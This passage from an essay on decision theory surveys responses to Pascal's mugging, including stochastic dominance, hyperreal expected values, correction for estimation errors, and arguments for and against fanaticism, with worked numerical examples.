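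Whether Pascal has to pay then depends on what he cares about. If he cares only about his own happy days, and is 50% sure that their total falls within a particular 20,000-day range, some one-day range has a probability of at least 1 in 40,000. The probability that the mugger will keep his promise, 10⁻¹⁶, is far smaller, so Pascal may refuse however much the mugger promises. But if he counts everyone's happiness, and his uncertainty about the total in the universe spans 10²⁰ days, with tails that thin out as slowly as Tarsney thinks they should, then paying 1 util for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days is the dominant option, and he must pay.

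Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world should be extremely uncertain how large that total is, partly because cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. He cautiously assumes a range worth a billion lives, or 2 × 10¹³ days at 20,000 days per life. The limit for a wallet worth one day is then around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and Pascal may refuse. But Tarsney believes the true range should be much wider.

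He also shows how the rule distinguishes ordinary gambles from remote ones. He assumes a 95% range of just 1,000 lives and a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death:

| Possible gain | Chance of the gain above which expected value favours the gamble | Chance above which the gamble is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | 25% | about 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | about 0.30% |

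The two rules almost agree for the small gain, but for the large one dominance requires a chance about twelve times as high. If a long shot is dominant anyway, Tarsney thinks this is a strong argument for taking it rather than an objection to the rule. Stochastic dominance therefore changes the verdict on a finite mugging by making refusal permissible in some circumstances, but it never shows that paying would be irrational. Under this rule, the size of distant galaxies can also affect whether an altruist may refuse to pay.

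### Different sizes of infinity

Ord's 2025 proposal keeps expected utility but calculates it with the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. An infinite sum gets its value from its list of running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the infinite sum ω. The totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are twice as large at every step, so that sum is 2ω.

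For the St. Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible prizes in order of size. Prizes of 2 and 4 utils each add 1, while prizes of 1 and 3 add nothing because the game never pays them. The running totals, which begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, grow like a logarithm. The game is therefore worth the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much.

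Even a one in a million chance of playing the game still has an infinite value, so an agent would give up a million utils for it. The game's value is also higher than any prize it can give, so someone who traded a guaranteed good of that value for a ticket would be certain to regret it. Ord accepts this regret as a drawback.

The proposal makes no difference to a finite mugging, because a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth 100 utils in the hyperreals too. Ord makes the same point about tiny chances of vast value in general, and guesses that the solution, if there is one, lies in limits on what morality can demand. It might be better to take the long shot but permissible not to. That could help someone whom a mugger asks to save strangers, but it helps Bostrom's Pascal less, because he expects to enjoy the days himself and is under no moral pressure to buy them.

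One argument for capping utility is that without a cap, we can't compare the values of St. Petersburg games. Ord's work removes much of this reason by using a number system in which we can compare them. Ord also thinks it would be rash to change our values in finite cases just to get rid of infinities.

### Planning for one's own errors

In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Arnauld hopes to protect Pascal without changing Pascal's utilities or decision rule. In Arnauld's simplest model, Pascal refuses the muggers who seem more honest and pays the others.

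Arnauld then tries a more realistic model, in which Pascal's estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These estimates are too high on average, because overestimating by a factor of ten adds more than underestimating by the same factor takes away. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times the middle value. Arnauld concludes that Pascal should often lower his estimates.

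In the dialogue's example, the true probabilities of muggers centre on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld says that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, but this doesn't follow from the assumptions. For that estimate, the true probability centres on about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸ with a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude. Its average is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², mostly because of the small chance that it is much higher. Pascal should therefore raise his estimate slightly. If his estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, as it was for Bostrom's mugger, he should multiply it by about 1,500.

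On these assumptions, Pascal needs to lower only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹², and planning makes him easier to mug at the odds he gave. A different model of his errors could favour him, but any correction would be finite, so he would still be reckless.

### Paying

Perhaps Pascal was right to hand over his wallet, if every way of refusing is this awkward. Hayden Wilkinson argues for something close to this in his 2022 article *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He uses "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than the certainty of a modest one. Beckstead and Thomas treat fanaticism as nearly the same as recklessness. Wilkinson's case rests largely on what you have to accept if you deny fanaticism, including a choice between intransitivity and refusing one of a series of excellent trades.

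Beckstead and Thomas, who don't endorse recklessness, give an example that makes such refusals look worse. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that no number of lives saved with a probability of 9.9% would be better. Now change the raffle so that a win normally saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time the mechanism fails and saves 999. This is surely an improvement. Change it again to 100,000 lives, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with an overall probability of 9.9%, and a failure saves nobody. Each change multiplies the lives normally saved by ten and saves one fewer if the mechanism fails. Anyone who denies that the final raffle is better than the first has to deny that one of these changes is an improvement or give up transitivity.

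They also argue that timid theories make our choices depend on what happens in places we can't affect. If the total value of the world is capped, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could have trivial value just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago. Under Tarsney's rule, such places can similarly affect what you may choose, but not how good the outcomes are.

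Kosonen presents the opposite case as a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to toss a coin. On heads he will create an enormous number of happy planets, and on tails everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that even over 20 million tosses, the chance of a single head is one in a number too large to write out. Pascal accepts because the number of planets is larger still, and the almost certain result is a billion years of torture. The case also undermines the common argument that maximising expected utility is the best policy in the long run, because refusing would almost certainly turn out better here, however long the run is.

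Recklessness also creates a problem with infinite rewards. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some very long but finite life to any fixed number of years. An infinite life would be even better, so the agent must also prefer a tiny chance of that. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. Anyone who pays Bostrom's mugger on these grounds will therefore have trouble resisting Pascal's Wager, unless they refuse to count infinite rewards at all.

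They do suggest a way to explain away our reluctance to pay. People find very large numbers hard to grasp, and in real life a stranger who offers such a reward is probably deceiving us. We may be unable to set that suspicion aside even when we imagine a case with stipulated odds. If so, our sense that paying is absurd is good evidence that we shouldn't trust real muggers, but weaker evidence against the theory.

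Balfour's version of the mugging removes most of the magic. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and says that a secret group is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep the power on. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million, so the probability of the whole story is 10⁻¹⁵. He has just read published estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, so buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation.

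Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. Buying the pint then saves a tenth of a life in expectation. At 20,000 days per life, this is 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

Choosing his probability after hearing the offer helps Pascal less here, because the mugger takes the size of the future from research that anyone can check, rather than inventing a number to outweigh Pascal's doubts. A cap on utility would have to be quite low to make a difference. If £2 could otherwise do a thousandth as much good as saving a life, and Pascal assigns the offer a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, he can safely refuse only if the cap is below 10¹² lives, little more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

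The mugger then tells Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. One road to the shops passes an important diplomatic building, and Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story in which the other shop's bright orange branding puts some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger replies that having a story for each shop doesn't make the two stories equally likely. By the figures Pascal accepted in the pub, if one road is 10⁻¹⁵ more likely to lead to extinction, taking it means an expected loss of a tenth of a life, and he should go to the other shop even if it is further away and more expensive.
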